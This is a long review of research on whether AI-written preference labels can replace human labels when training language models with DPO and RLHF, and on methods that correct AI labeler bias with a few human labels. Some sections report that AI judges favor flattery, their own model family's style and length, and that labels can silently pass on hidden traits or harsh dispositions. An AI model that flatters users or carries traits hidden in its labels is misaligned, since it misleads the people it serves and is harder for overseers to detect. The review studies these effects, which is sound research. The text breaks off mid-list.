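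Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, started from the same setup and added a weight for each pair. Their labelers had 125 million and 500 million parameters, and learned from 30% of the human labels in most experiments. The labeler gives each response a score, and the weight depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(\text{gap}) - 0.5\big)$$

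Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by a weight that grows with the gap. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, so the pair hardly affects the policy. A gap of 0.8 gives 0.38, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. The policy therefore learns mostly from the pairs that are easy for the labeler.

The researchers measured how often a reward model scored the trained policy's response above the SFT model's. These are averages over three datasets, with the same pairs in each column:

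| Policy | Human labels | Weak labels | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

Without weighting, the weak labels performed about as well as the human ones. Weighting gave them a small lead, and the pattern was similar with two variants of DPO. In a separate comparison, a policy trained using a labeler that had learned from 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, while a policy trained on all of the human labels scored 69.7%.

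Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a lead of 0.6 points means very little. They also applied the weights only to the AI labels. Human labels might have gained just as much from giving close calls less weight, in which case the improvement would come from the weighting rather than the labeler. The results also measure each method's improvement over an SFT model trained on that method's own chosen responses, so a higher percentage doesn't guarantee better final answers.

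A small labeler can still be useful, but both studies used some human labels. Tao and Li came close to the human-label result with people labeling as little as a sixteenth of the data, around 6,000 pairs. That supports replacing *most* human labels. The Google experiment with a small labeler that learned only from its prompt is better evidence for replacing all of them, although the researchers used human labels to help choose that prompt.

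### The objection that the policy is copying a stronger model

Much of the enthusiasm for RLAIF came from policies that clearly beat their SFT starting points. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suggest that these policies may have improved because a stronger model had become involved. In popular recipes of the time, GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers for SFT, and the stronger GPT-4 then supplied the preference labels. Developers could have had GPT-4 write the examples in the first place.

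To test this, the researchers took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In the RLAIF pipeline, they first trained a model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between this SFT model's answer and GPT-3.5's, and the researchers trained the policy on these choices with DPO. The split was reasonable because using all the prompts for SFT had added very little over using 10%. The competing policy imitated GPT-4's own answers to every prompt and had no preference training.

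GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 test instructions. The labeler and the evaluator were therefore the same model, using the same prompt. This should have favored RLAIF, which trains the policy directly on the evaluator's preferences.

RLAIF improved on SFT with GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this combination for every base model tested, from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT examples and supplied the labels, the preference step added little or nothing. The researchers found the same when Claude wrote the examples, supplied the labels and judged the results.

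They illustrate one possible reason with a simulation. It has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers brings the policy close to the teacher's level. Training on 500,000 labeled pairs of its own answers improves the policy but leaves it well below that level, because the pairs contain hardly any excellent answers to reward. Labeled pairs could work better than imitation if the policy sometimes wrote answers better than the teacher's, because the labels could pick those out while imitation would still aim for the 80th percentile.

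Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People paid to write thousands of answers may write worse ones than they would choose as readers. Preference training can close that gap, and earlier work found clear gains from RLHF over SFT. For a language model, unlike a person, reading and comparing two long answers can take more computation than writing one.

This objection undermines the inference from "RLAIF beat SFT" to "the AI labels were good". It isn't evidence for human labels, because the experiment had no human-label condition and the winning method also got its data from AI. The objection applies less to the Google study, which mainly compared AI labels with human labels and used the same starting policy for both. But the study's main labeler was much larger than the policy, and a policy trained to imitate the labeler's own summaries might have beaten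 both the AI-label and human-label policies.

The best reply comes from experiments in which the policy had no stronger model to copy. In the Google study, a labeler the same size as the policy produced a clear gain over SFT, and the researchers reported improvement even when both were the same checkpoint. The 125-million-parameter labeler couldn't have written better answers than a policy a hundred times its size, although it could pass on what it had learned from human labels.

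A model can improve from its own labels only if it recognizes good answers more reliably than it writes them. *Position* (2026) states this condition for self-improvement in general, with summarization as an example. Sharma and colleagues doubt that it usually holds, citing evidence that language models are often better at generating answers than at telling them apart. The condition may hold for some tasks and not others. It's easier to notice that a summary leaves out the main point than to write a good summary, but judging a long legal argument may take as much knowledge as writing it.

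Later work on related methods supports parts of both positions. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisited four published comparisons between SFT and on-policy distillation, in which a policy learns from a teacher's feedback on responses the policy writes. Properly tuning the SFT baseline raised its results by 1.3 to 6.9 points. Weak baselines can therefore make a more elaborate method look better than it is, much as Sharma and colleagues suspected.

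*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 128 problems with worked solutions from a teacher. Imitating the solutions raised the model's average score by 3.0 points, while two reinforcement learning methods that used the same solutions as hints raised it by 9.0 and 10.5 points. Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than copy a teacher, but the rewards here came from checking answers, which is a more dependable signal than a preference label.

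Developers have also found a way to combine copying with feedback. In on-policy distillation, as Lambert describes it, the policy writes a response and the teacher scores every token in it:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the token the policy wrote and *s<sub>t</sub>* is everything before it. If the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.3 and the policy gives it 0.1, the score is log 3, about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. Scoring each token gives the policy far more information than a single label for a whole response. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are among the models trained this way.

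A developer with a better model to learn from may not need any preference labels for many tasks. The developers of the strongest models have no better model to learn from, so it still matters to them whether AI labels can replace human ones.

### Which labels people still supply

Public descriptions of current models suggest that AI feedback has replaced human labels most extensively in open research. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open models trained on AI-judged preferences. In the UltraFeedback recipe, four models answer a prompt and an AI judge scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and is paired with one of the other three at random.

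Developers went further with Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, using response pairs that nobody had judged. They paired responses from a large and a small model of the same family and always treated the large model's response as better. Melikidze and colleagues found that such pairs worked well only with DPO. They instead select pairs with a large predicted difference in quality and send those to an AI judge. Their method matched or beat earlier approaches with as little as a sixth of the labeled data, though they say they do not aim to fully replace human preferences.

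The largest laboratories still pay people for feedback. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and in the card for Claude Opus 5 from earlier that year, Anthropic says that crowdworkers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic also trains on synthetic data and aims for behavior that fits its constitution. Four years after introducing RLAIF, it therefore uses written principles alongside human preferences.

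OpenAI's descriptions are more general. The training data for GPT-5.6 includes material from users, human trainers and researchers, which could be example answers, preference labels or both. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists synthetic data and human-generated text among the sources. It also attributes part of that model's improved alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning.

According to Lambert, AI-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because they are better than what most human writers produce at scale. The evidence on preference labels is more mixed. Academic work finds AI labels comparable to human ones, yet the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some of that data's value may come from real users' prompts or from signals in how they use a product, which an AI labeler doesn't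 supply.

These laboratories still use human labels, even though they have the best AI labelers and would save money by relying on them alone. This is only weak evidence against full replacement, because price matters less to them than to a university group. At $10 each, 100,000 human labels cost $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A laboratory might pay that for a slight gain in quality, or just to check its AI labelers.

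## The case for keeping human labels as the standard

Someone who wants to keep human labels as the standard can accept most of the case for replacement. AI labels are cheap, and the Google policies did tie on summaries and helpfulness. The objection is about what each kind of label measures. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, define the target as the share of users who prefer one response to another:

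$$p^*(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\text{number of users who prefer } A}{\text{number of users}}$$

If 7 of 10 users prefer response A, the target is 0.7. A label from one randomly chosen user favors A 70% of the time, so a single label is a poor estimate, but the average of many approaches 0.7. An AI labeler has its own probability of choosing A, say 0.9, and asking it a thousand times only gives a more precise estimate of 0.9. Defenders of human labels argue that the two probabilities differ in predictable ways, and that where they differ, the users are right by definition.

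### Length, lists and flattery

To find out which features sway a judge, researchers have to change one feature and keep the rest the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to make it longer or to add a list, jargon, agreement with the user or vague claims. The model then rewrote the result without that feature, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. People judged 100 pairs for each of the five features, with three votes per pair. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI evaluators (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

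The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The AI evaluators differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An AI labeler makes the same kind of choice as these evaluators, so a policy trained on its labels would probably learn to flatter.

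*Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested a related weakness by telling the judging model which answer the user preferred. On four datasets of subjective preferences, accuracy ranged from 24% for a small Qwen model to 58.5% for GPT-4o. An AI labeler could make the same mistake whenever a conversation reveals what the user hopes to hear.

The usual reply is that people have these tastes too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that human annotators systematically reward flattery and that length distorts their preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses in the reward models' training data had a list or similar structure, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. The French government runs a public site where visitors compare chatbots and vote, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers.

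Human labels are also biased, but their length bias is sometimes tiny. In the human-labeled pairs that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found no meaningful length difference between the responses chosen and rejected by either people or GPT-3.5-Turbo, though they capped responses at 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

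AI models don't always favor length more than people do. *DSArena* (2026) compared people with three AI evaluators on 500 pairs of data-analysis runs, and people chose the wordier run 2.9 points more often than the evaluators did. The evaluators had a stronger preference for visible effort, picking the run with more tool calls 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for people.

Human labelers did better in the direct comparison on flattery, but that comparison used 2025 models and only 100 pairs. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier findings that annotators reward flattery. People may resist flattery when the two answers are otherwise alike but fall for it when they are also weighing accuracy and detail.

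Human labels offer less protection than these comparisons suggest, because the reward model can exaggerate their biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly each feature predicted which of their rewritten answers was chosen. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who mildly disliked the features, and +0.36 for a reward model trained on data that the researchers treat as human preferences. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses reduced how often the model disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained.

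Correcting for verbosity can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models trained on data curated against verbosity sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a longer correct one. Rubrics can also favor longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses met more of those criteria.

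### The labeler's own style

An AI labeler may also favor text that resembles its own. This bias is hard to measure because the text it favors may actually be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge their own and one another's answers to 194 prompts. Each family judged every pairing in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

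The researchers then compared the judges on the same responses. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Answers from all four families did better with their own family's judge. The advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. A simpler method, comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others, would have made Qwen look heavily biased because its answers were the strongest, and Yi almost unbiased because its answers were the weakest.

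Familiarity seems to explain the AI judges' preference for their own model family better than quality does. On average, the judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the preference by 61%. Two people who didn't know which models had written the texts reached the same verdict on 266 of 400 pairs, and adjusting for those verdicts did not reduce the preference. The statistical association with familiarity doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

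Style seems to be a large part of that familiarity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so there was no prose style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the judging was blind. It returned when researchers labeled a selection as the judge's own, even if another model had made it. Removing the style from a response is harder for developers than withholding its author from a labeler, which they can do easily.

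How much an AI labeler's preference for its own model family affects training depends on where the responses come from. If the policy wrote both responses, they come from the same family, so this preference has little effect on which one the labeler chooses. It matters more in the UltraFeedback recipe, where different models answer the same prompt. Even with one policy, though, a labeler that consistently favors familiar phrasing would gradually pull the policy toward the labeler's style.

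In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the extra credit that a trained model gets when its evaluator is related to the model that supplied its training data. In the experiment most like RLAIF, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human-written answers. They then used DPO to train one version on GPT-4o's labels and another on Gemini 1.5's, and had both labelers evaluate both versions.

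The leakage score measures how far a policy's win rate rises above its average across the two evaluators when its own labeler is the evaluator, as a percentage of that average. For labels, the score was 5.2%, so a policy with an average win rate of 50% would get 52.6% from its own labeler and 47.4% from the other one. When GPT-4o and Gemini wrote the training answers instead, the score was 23.6%, which would make those win rates about 62% and 38%.

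A labeler's taste therefore affects the policy through its labels, but much less than through answers it writes. The 5.2% figure is rough because it comes from a single pair of labelers and is the average of 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on another. Leakage mainly undermines results from AI evaluators. It can't have directly inflated the Google study's win rates, which came from human evaluators.

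### Traits hidden in the labels

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) looked for a bias that, unlike those above, a person could not see by reading the pairs. They had a neutral model write sequences of numbers and a second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, judge them. After DPO on those judgments, the first model was more likely to name that animal as its favorite, and checking the sequences for references to animals could not have revealed the cause. The shift was clear for cats and lions and slight for pandas.

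However, the researchers ranked the sequences by how much more probable each was under the judge's biased instructions than under neutral ones. When they instead asked the judge to choose in text, as most labelers do, the effect was much weaker and often reversed.

Kim and Choi (2026) extended the idea to reinforcement learning with a judge's scores in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and detected a transferred preference in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The effects were small. To illustrate their size, they describe one that changes the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. The method also passed on some undesirable dispositions from judges that favored, for example, rude or harsh answers.

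Neither paper shows that a labeler asked to pick the better summary will pass on hidden traits, and the text-verdict result suggests that it might not. Using a labeler from a different family than the policy still seems a sensible precaution. The Google study did not do this, since every model in its main pipeline belonged to the PaLM 2 family. A single AI labeler's quirks affect every label, while a human-labeled dataset usually includes many annotators, and some of their quirks will cancel out.

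### When people disagree for good reasons

Most preference datasets keep one label per pair, which treats disagreement between annotators as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two such datasets. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

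The researchers then classified the causes of disagreement in a sample of pairs, often finding several at once:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Annotators can be right to prefer either one, depending on whether they want a quick answer or help deciding.

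When people are split over which of two responses is better, a good labeler would give each a probability near 0.5 of being preferred. Zhang and colleagues found that AI evaluators instead kept picking a winner. This penalized models that refused an unsafe request or asked for clarification, even where some annotators approved.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested whether an AI labeler's soft labels reveal disagreement among people, using 961 comparisons that several people had judged. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with human disagreement, and not at all for a small Llama model choosing between paired responses.

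The best reply to the argument that AI feedback erases disagreement is that ordinary RLHF does too. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human labels, and the models separated contested pairs almost as confidently as pairs that people agreed on, even when the training data included every individual vote. Much of the erasure therefore comes from the reward model, and switching back to human labels would not fix it.

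Individual human votes make a fix possible, though. The same researchers trained a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each response instead of one number, and it was better at telling pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, rose by 0.16. An AI labeler can supply the information in those votes only if it can predict how people's preferences differ.

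There is some evidence that labelers know a little. Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama 3 70B vote ten times on each training pair and computed a margin from the votes:

$$m = \frac{|\text{votes for } A - 5|}{5}$$

If ten people choose between two responses, an 8–2 split gives a margin of 0.6 and a 5–5 split gives zero. The reward model was trained to separate the two responses further when the margin was large. To test it, three annotators guessed how ten people would divide on each of 150 pairs. The reward model's correlation with these guesses rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on questions with one correct answer. The gain is small, and it was measured against guesses rather than real votes.

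*Judging with Confidence* (2025) goes further and fine-tunes AI raters to predict the full spread of human judgments. Developers could also use several different models, since disagreement among them might be a usable warning that a pair is contested. Across 14 annotation studies, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on texts that divided people. However, the tasks mainly involved labeling texts rather than choosing between chatbot answers.

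Asking one labeler to answer on behalf of different groups has worked less well. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested persona prompting, which tells a model to answer as, say, a person over 50. The method sometimes moved predictions in the wrong direction, and it failed "precisely for the groups it is meant to represent". *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which also had mixed or negative results. For now, the evidence is against the claim that prompting can replace labels from the groups themselves.

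### Votes from real users

If labels are supposed to predict what users like, votes on public websites offer another test. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Popular questions attract more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels. They then asked language models to write an answer aimed at each level.

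When aiming for more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real answers with more explicit reasoning got slightly fewer votes, while those with more emotional appeal and memorable expression got more. A predictor trained to recognize the level of AI-written answers from these features ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, but its correlation on real answers was −0.07.

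AI models did little better when they judged the real answers directly. Each question in the test below had four answers, so random guessing would pick the most popular one 25% of the time.

| AI model ranking the answers | Average correlation with votes | Found the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.18 | 16% |
| Llama | 0.00 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | −0.08 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | −0.13 | 14% |

The low success rates may partly reflect ties. Three of the four models had a median correlation of 0.258 or −0.258, which results when a judge gives three of four answers the same score. Votes are also hard to predict from text alone because they depend on timing, the author's reputation and what a site shows. The researchers' own predictor reached only 0.36.

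The last experiment weakens this apparently strong support for human labels. The researchers showed annotators pairs of answers, one real and one AI-written, and asked which they would rather like or endorse. The annotators chose the AI's answer in 60.4% of 134 comparisons (95% confidence interval: 52% to 68%). They also thought the real answer looked more human in 93% of cases.

A preference label records this kind of side-by-side choice. The votes therefore show that AI preferences can differ from user engagement, but not that human preference labels would match engagement any better. The researchers could have tested this by asking annotators to rank the same real answers that the AI models ranked. Without that comparison, the study gives reason to doubt both kinds of label as measures of what users respond to.

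### Who decides what counts as better?

If an assistant's purpose is to satisfy people, their judgment defines success, and an AI label is at best an accurate prediction of that judgment. This argument from human authority doesn't depend on any of the measurements above. Even the Google study relied on people to judge the finished policies.

This is a good argument for keeping people as evaluators, but it doesn't settle who should label the training data. A developer could accept human judgment as final and still train on AI labels, as long as people judged the resulting policy favorably. Defenders who also want to require human training labels need the evidence about bias and disagreement, because those are the reasons to expect that people would like a policy trained on AI labels less.

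Human labels are also a weaker standard on questions of fact, because the answer doesn't depend on the annotator's preferences and the annotator can be wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared a person's judgments with GPT-4o's on whether a cited passage supported a sentence. An independent person rechecked a sample of their disagreements without seeing either verdict, and agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first person 31%.

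Even on matters of taste, people's answers depend on how they are asked. Bansal and colleagues collected human scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, separately, human choices between pairs. The scores and choices disagreed on 58% of comparisons for humans and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These disagreements include cases where two responses got equal scores but the annotator still picked one, so outright reversals were less common.

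The form of the question also changed which system came out ahead, so a developer who wants to defer to people still has to decide whether to ask them for scores or comparisons. The researchers built one system that picked responses using AI scores and another that used AI choices between pairs. When people compared responses directly, the pair-based system led the base model by 11.2 points and the score-based system led it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the pair-based system led by 4 points and the score-based system by 5.

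Human labels also depend on which people give them. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This is probably a low estimate, because pairs that produce agreement within both groups are likely to be easier. The two experts assigned to a pair gave different verdicts about half the time.

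Crowd workers are not the public. Collecting more labels from them brings the average closer to what they prefer, and users may prefer something else. But AI labels don't solve this. Jha also tested three open models as judges, and all of them agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Developers who worry that crowd workers don't represent their users would do better to recruit other people than to switch to AI labels.

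The last reply is that a written constitution is also human input. Padmakumar and colleagues mention such principles as an alternative to learning from individual preferences. One advantage of principles is that they can reflect a person's considered aims better than a label that records a momentary choice. For example, someone who wants honest advice may still pick the flattering answer when shown two responses, and a rule against flattery would correct for this. If people do reward flattery, as the earlier findings suggest, this is a reason not to treat their labels as final.

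When an AI labeler decides which response follows a constitution, its biases toward length, lists and familiar text can affect how it applies a word like "helpful". People can choose the goal by writing the constitution, but they still need to judge actual responses to find out whether the labeler applies it as they intended.

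## The case for many AI labels corrected by a few human ones

Developers can have an AI labeler judge most of the pairs in a dataset, pay people to judge a small share, and use the human labels to correct the AI ones. Supporters of this approach agree that human judgment is the standard and that AI labels are biased. They argue that a few thousand human labels can reveal a systematic bias well enough to correct it across millions of pairs. Developers still need to know how many human labels this takes and which pairs people should judge.

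### Why pooling leaves the bias in

The simplest way to combine AI and human labels is to pool them in one training set, but Lee and colleagues found no improvement over human labels alone when they did this. A made-up example shows why pooling does so little to correct bias. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, each with a long and a short response, and the AI labeler picks the long one in 60% of them, while people would pick it in 55%. The developer pays people to label 400 more pairs, and they pick the long response in 56% of those. The pooled dataset favors the long response in 6,224 of 10,400 pairs, or 59.8%.

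The human labels make up about 4% of the data, so they remove only about 4% of the bias. If the developer then buys more AI labels, the figure moves back toward 60%.

The same 400 human labels are more useful if the AI labeler judges those pairs too. Suppose it picks the long response on 61% of them, while people pick it on 56%. The AI labeler's rate is 5 points too high, so the developer subtracts 5 points from its 60% on the full dataset and gets 55%. This is also a better estimate than the 56% from the human labels alone, because the AI labels show that the long response wins slightly more often in the 400 pairs than in the full dataset.

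The correction has its own margin of error. If the AI labeler and the human labelers disagree on 15% of the 400 pairs, the 5-point estimate could be off by about 3.8 points either way. Buying more AI labels doesn't shrink that margin, but labeling 1,600 pairs by hand would halve it. The same limit applies when developers evaluate a finished policy with AI labels to save on human ones.

### Subtracting the bias from the loss

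Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this subtraction to DPO. Statisticians have long used similar corrections in survey sampling. The new method, debiased DPO, starts with the ordinary DPO loss on the *N* AI-labeled pairs. The AI labeler then judges the *n* human-labeled pairs as well, and the researchers compute the loss on each of those pairs twice, once with each label. The average difference estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss, and they subtract it:

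$$L_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \Big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the policy's DPO loss on one pair, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a weight that equals 1 when the same model wrote both sets of responses. If the two labels agree on a pair, the bracketed term is zero, so only disagreements affect the correction.

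If a policy's implied reward is 0.8 higher for the long response on every pair in the example, its loss on each pair is 0.37 when the label favors the long response and 1.17 when the label favors the short one.

| Labels | Share favoring the long response | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI, on 10,000 pairs | 60% | 0.69 |
| AI, on the 400 shared pairs | 61% | 0.68 |
| Human, on the 400 shared pairs | 56% | 0.72 |
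| Debiased | 55% | 0.69 − (0.68 − 0.72) = 0.73 |

The correction raises the loss because this policy favors long responses too much. If the gap has to be the same on every pair, the loss from the AI labels alone is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference. The debiased loss is lowest at 0.20, or a 55% preference.

The number of human labels needed depends on how often the AI labeler and people disagree. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the contribution of the human sample depends on the disagreement rate divided by *n*, the number of human labels. An AI labeler that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs therefore needs about a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40%. A developer can't tell from the bound whether that means 500 labels or 50,000.

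The formula also has a weakness that ordinary DPO lacks. Where the two labels disagree, the bracket equals plus or minus the policy's reward gap. The ordinary loss levels off once the policy fits a pair, but this term keeps falling at a constant rate as the gap grows in favor of the human's choice. A large policy could memorize the few disagreements and widen those gaps indefinitely. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that rewards are bounded. A developer would have to stop training early or limit the gaps some other way.

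### When another model wrote the human-labeled responses

Human labels often come from an older public dataset, whose responses may be very different from the ones the AI labeler is judging. A labeler that overrates length might do more damage among responses that vary a lot in length, for example. Debiased DPO therefore gives more weight to human-labeled pairs that resemble the AI-labeled ones:

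$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(A|x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(B|x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(B|x)}$$

In this formula, π<sub>AI</sub> is the model that wrote the responses in the AI-labeled set, and π<sub>human</sub> is the source of the responses in the human-labeled set. If π<sub>AI</sub> is twice as likely as π<sub>human</sub> to write response A and 1.5 times as likely to write response B, the pair gets a weight of 3.

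Weights can become extreme because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. If π<sub>AI</sub> is just 5% more likely to write each token, the ratio for a 100-token response is about 130, and the weight for a pair of such responses is about 17,000. That one pair could outweigh all the others. Weighting also can't help if the human-labeled set contains nothing like the responses that need correcting.

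Xia and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of pairs. For a second method, described below, they also clip every weight to between 0.8 and 1.25. Clipping stops a single pair from dominating, but a pair that should have a weight of 3 gets only 1.25, so some of the bias can return.

In the summarization experiment, setting the classifier's weights to 1 lowered debiased DPO's win rate from 74.6% to 74.0%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. That is reassuring for this dataset, but the weights may have mattered little because the two sets of responses were similar. The weights also account only for differences in the responses. The theory assumes that the prompts in both sets come from the same distribution, so human labels on casual questions might not correct an AI labeler's bias on legal ones.

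### Experiments with models in place of people

The researchers tested debiased DPO on movie-review sentiment, Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue. They deliberately biased the AI labelers toward the first response in the sentiment task, longer summaries in the Reddit task, and responses to which the labeler assigned a higher probability in the dialogue task. The labelers agreed with the target labels on 63% to 67% of pairs.

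All the target labels came from models. A sentiment model labeled the movie reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators on summarization and dialogue. By default, 20% of the pairs had target labels. The table compares debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the pooled labels and with DPO trained on target labels for every pair. Win rates are against the SFT model for sentiment, reference summaries for summarization, and the dataset's chosen responses for dialogue.

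| Task and evaluator | Pooled labels | Debiased DPO | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiased DPO did better than pooling in every row and closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to full target labeling. For summaries and dialogue, the GPT-6 Luna results are more independent, because Claude Haiku both supplied the target labels and judged the policies. The margins of error are about 1 point for sentiment and summaries and 2 points for dialogue. They are based on a single trained policy per method, so another training run could change the smaller gains.

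Xia and colleagues also varied the share of target labels on summaries. With Claude Haiku as the evaluator, debiased DPO with 10% target labels (73.4%) slightly beat pooling with 30% (72.5%). With GPT-6 Luna as the evaluator, the two were about level. Even with 30% target labels, debiased DPO reached only 76.3% under Claude Haiku, 5 points short of full target labeling.

The comparisons don't include a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with target labels. Such a policy might have done just as well, given a labeler that is wrong on more than a third of pairs. So the experiments show that subtracting the bias is better than pooling the labels, but not that the AI labels were worth including.

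Their second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), directly estimates the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to one from the starting model, without relying on the Bradley-Terry model. At each training step, the policy writes new responses, the AI labeler compares them with the starting model's, and DIPO subtracts the bias measured on the human-labeled pairs. The weights now depend on the current policy, so they can become more extreme as the policy moves away from its starting point.

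The results for DIPO were mixed. On summaries, its win rate was 69.8% with Claude Haiku as the evaluator, compared with 65.6% for the same method without debiasing. With GPT-6 Luna as the evaluator, debiasing lowered the win rate from 67.7% to 67.0%. A version called DIPO+, which adds a term based only on the target labels, reached 75.8% with Haiku and 72.2% with Luna. Xia and colleagues point out that the extra term halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further. A run with half the penalty but without the extra term would have separated the two effects.

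### Human labels as examples and filters

Human labels can also improve the AI labels before training starts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and used those to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

In the first stage, people and language models worked through about a million pairs over eight rounds. Language models began by describing each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs and corrected the descriptions. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels formed the "gold" set, and the AI labels formed the "silver" set. Each round had three steps:

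1. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver set and kept the version that best matched the gold set.
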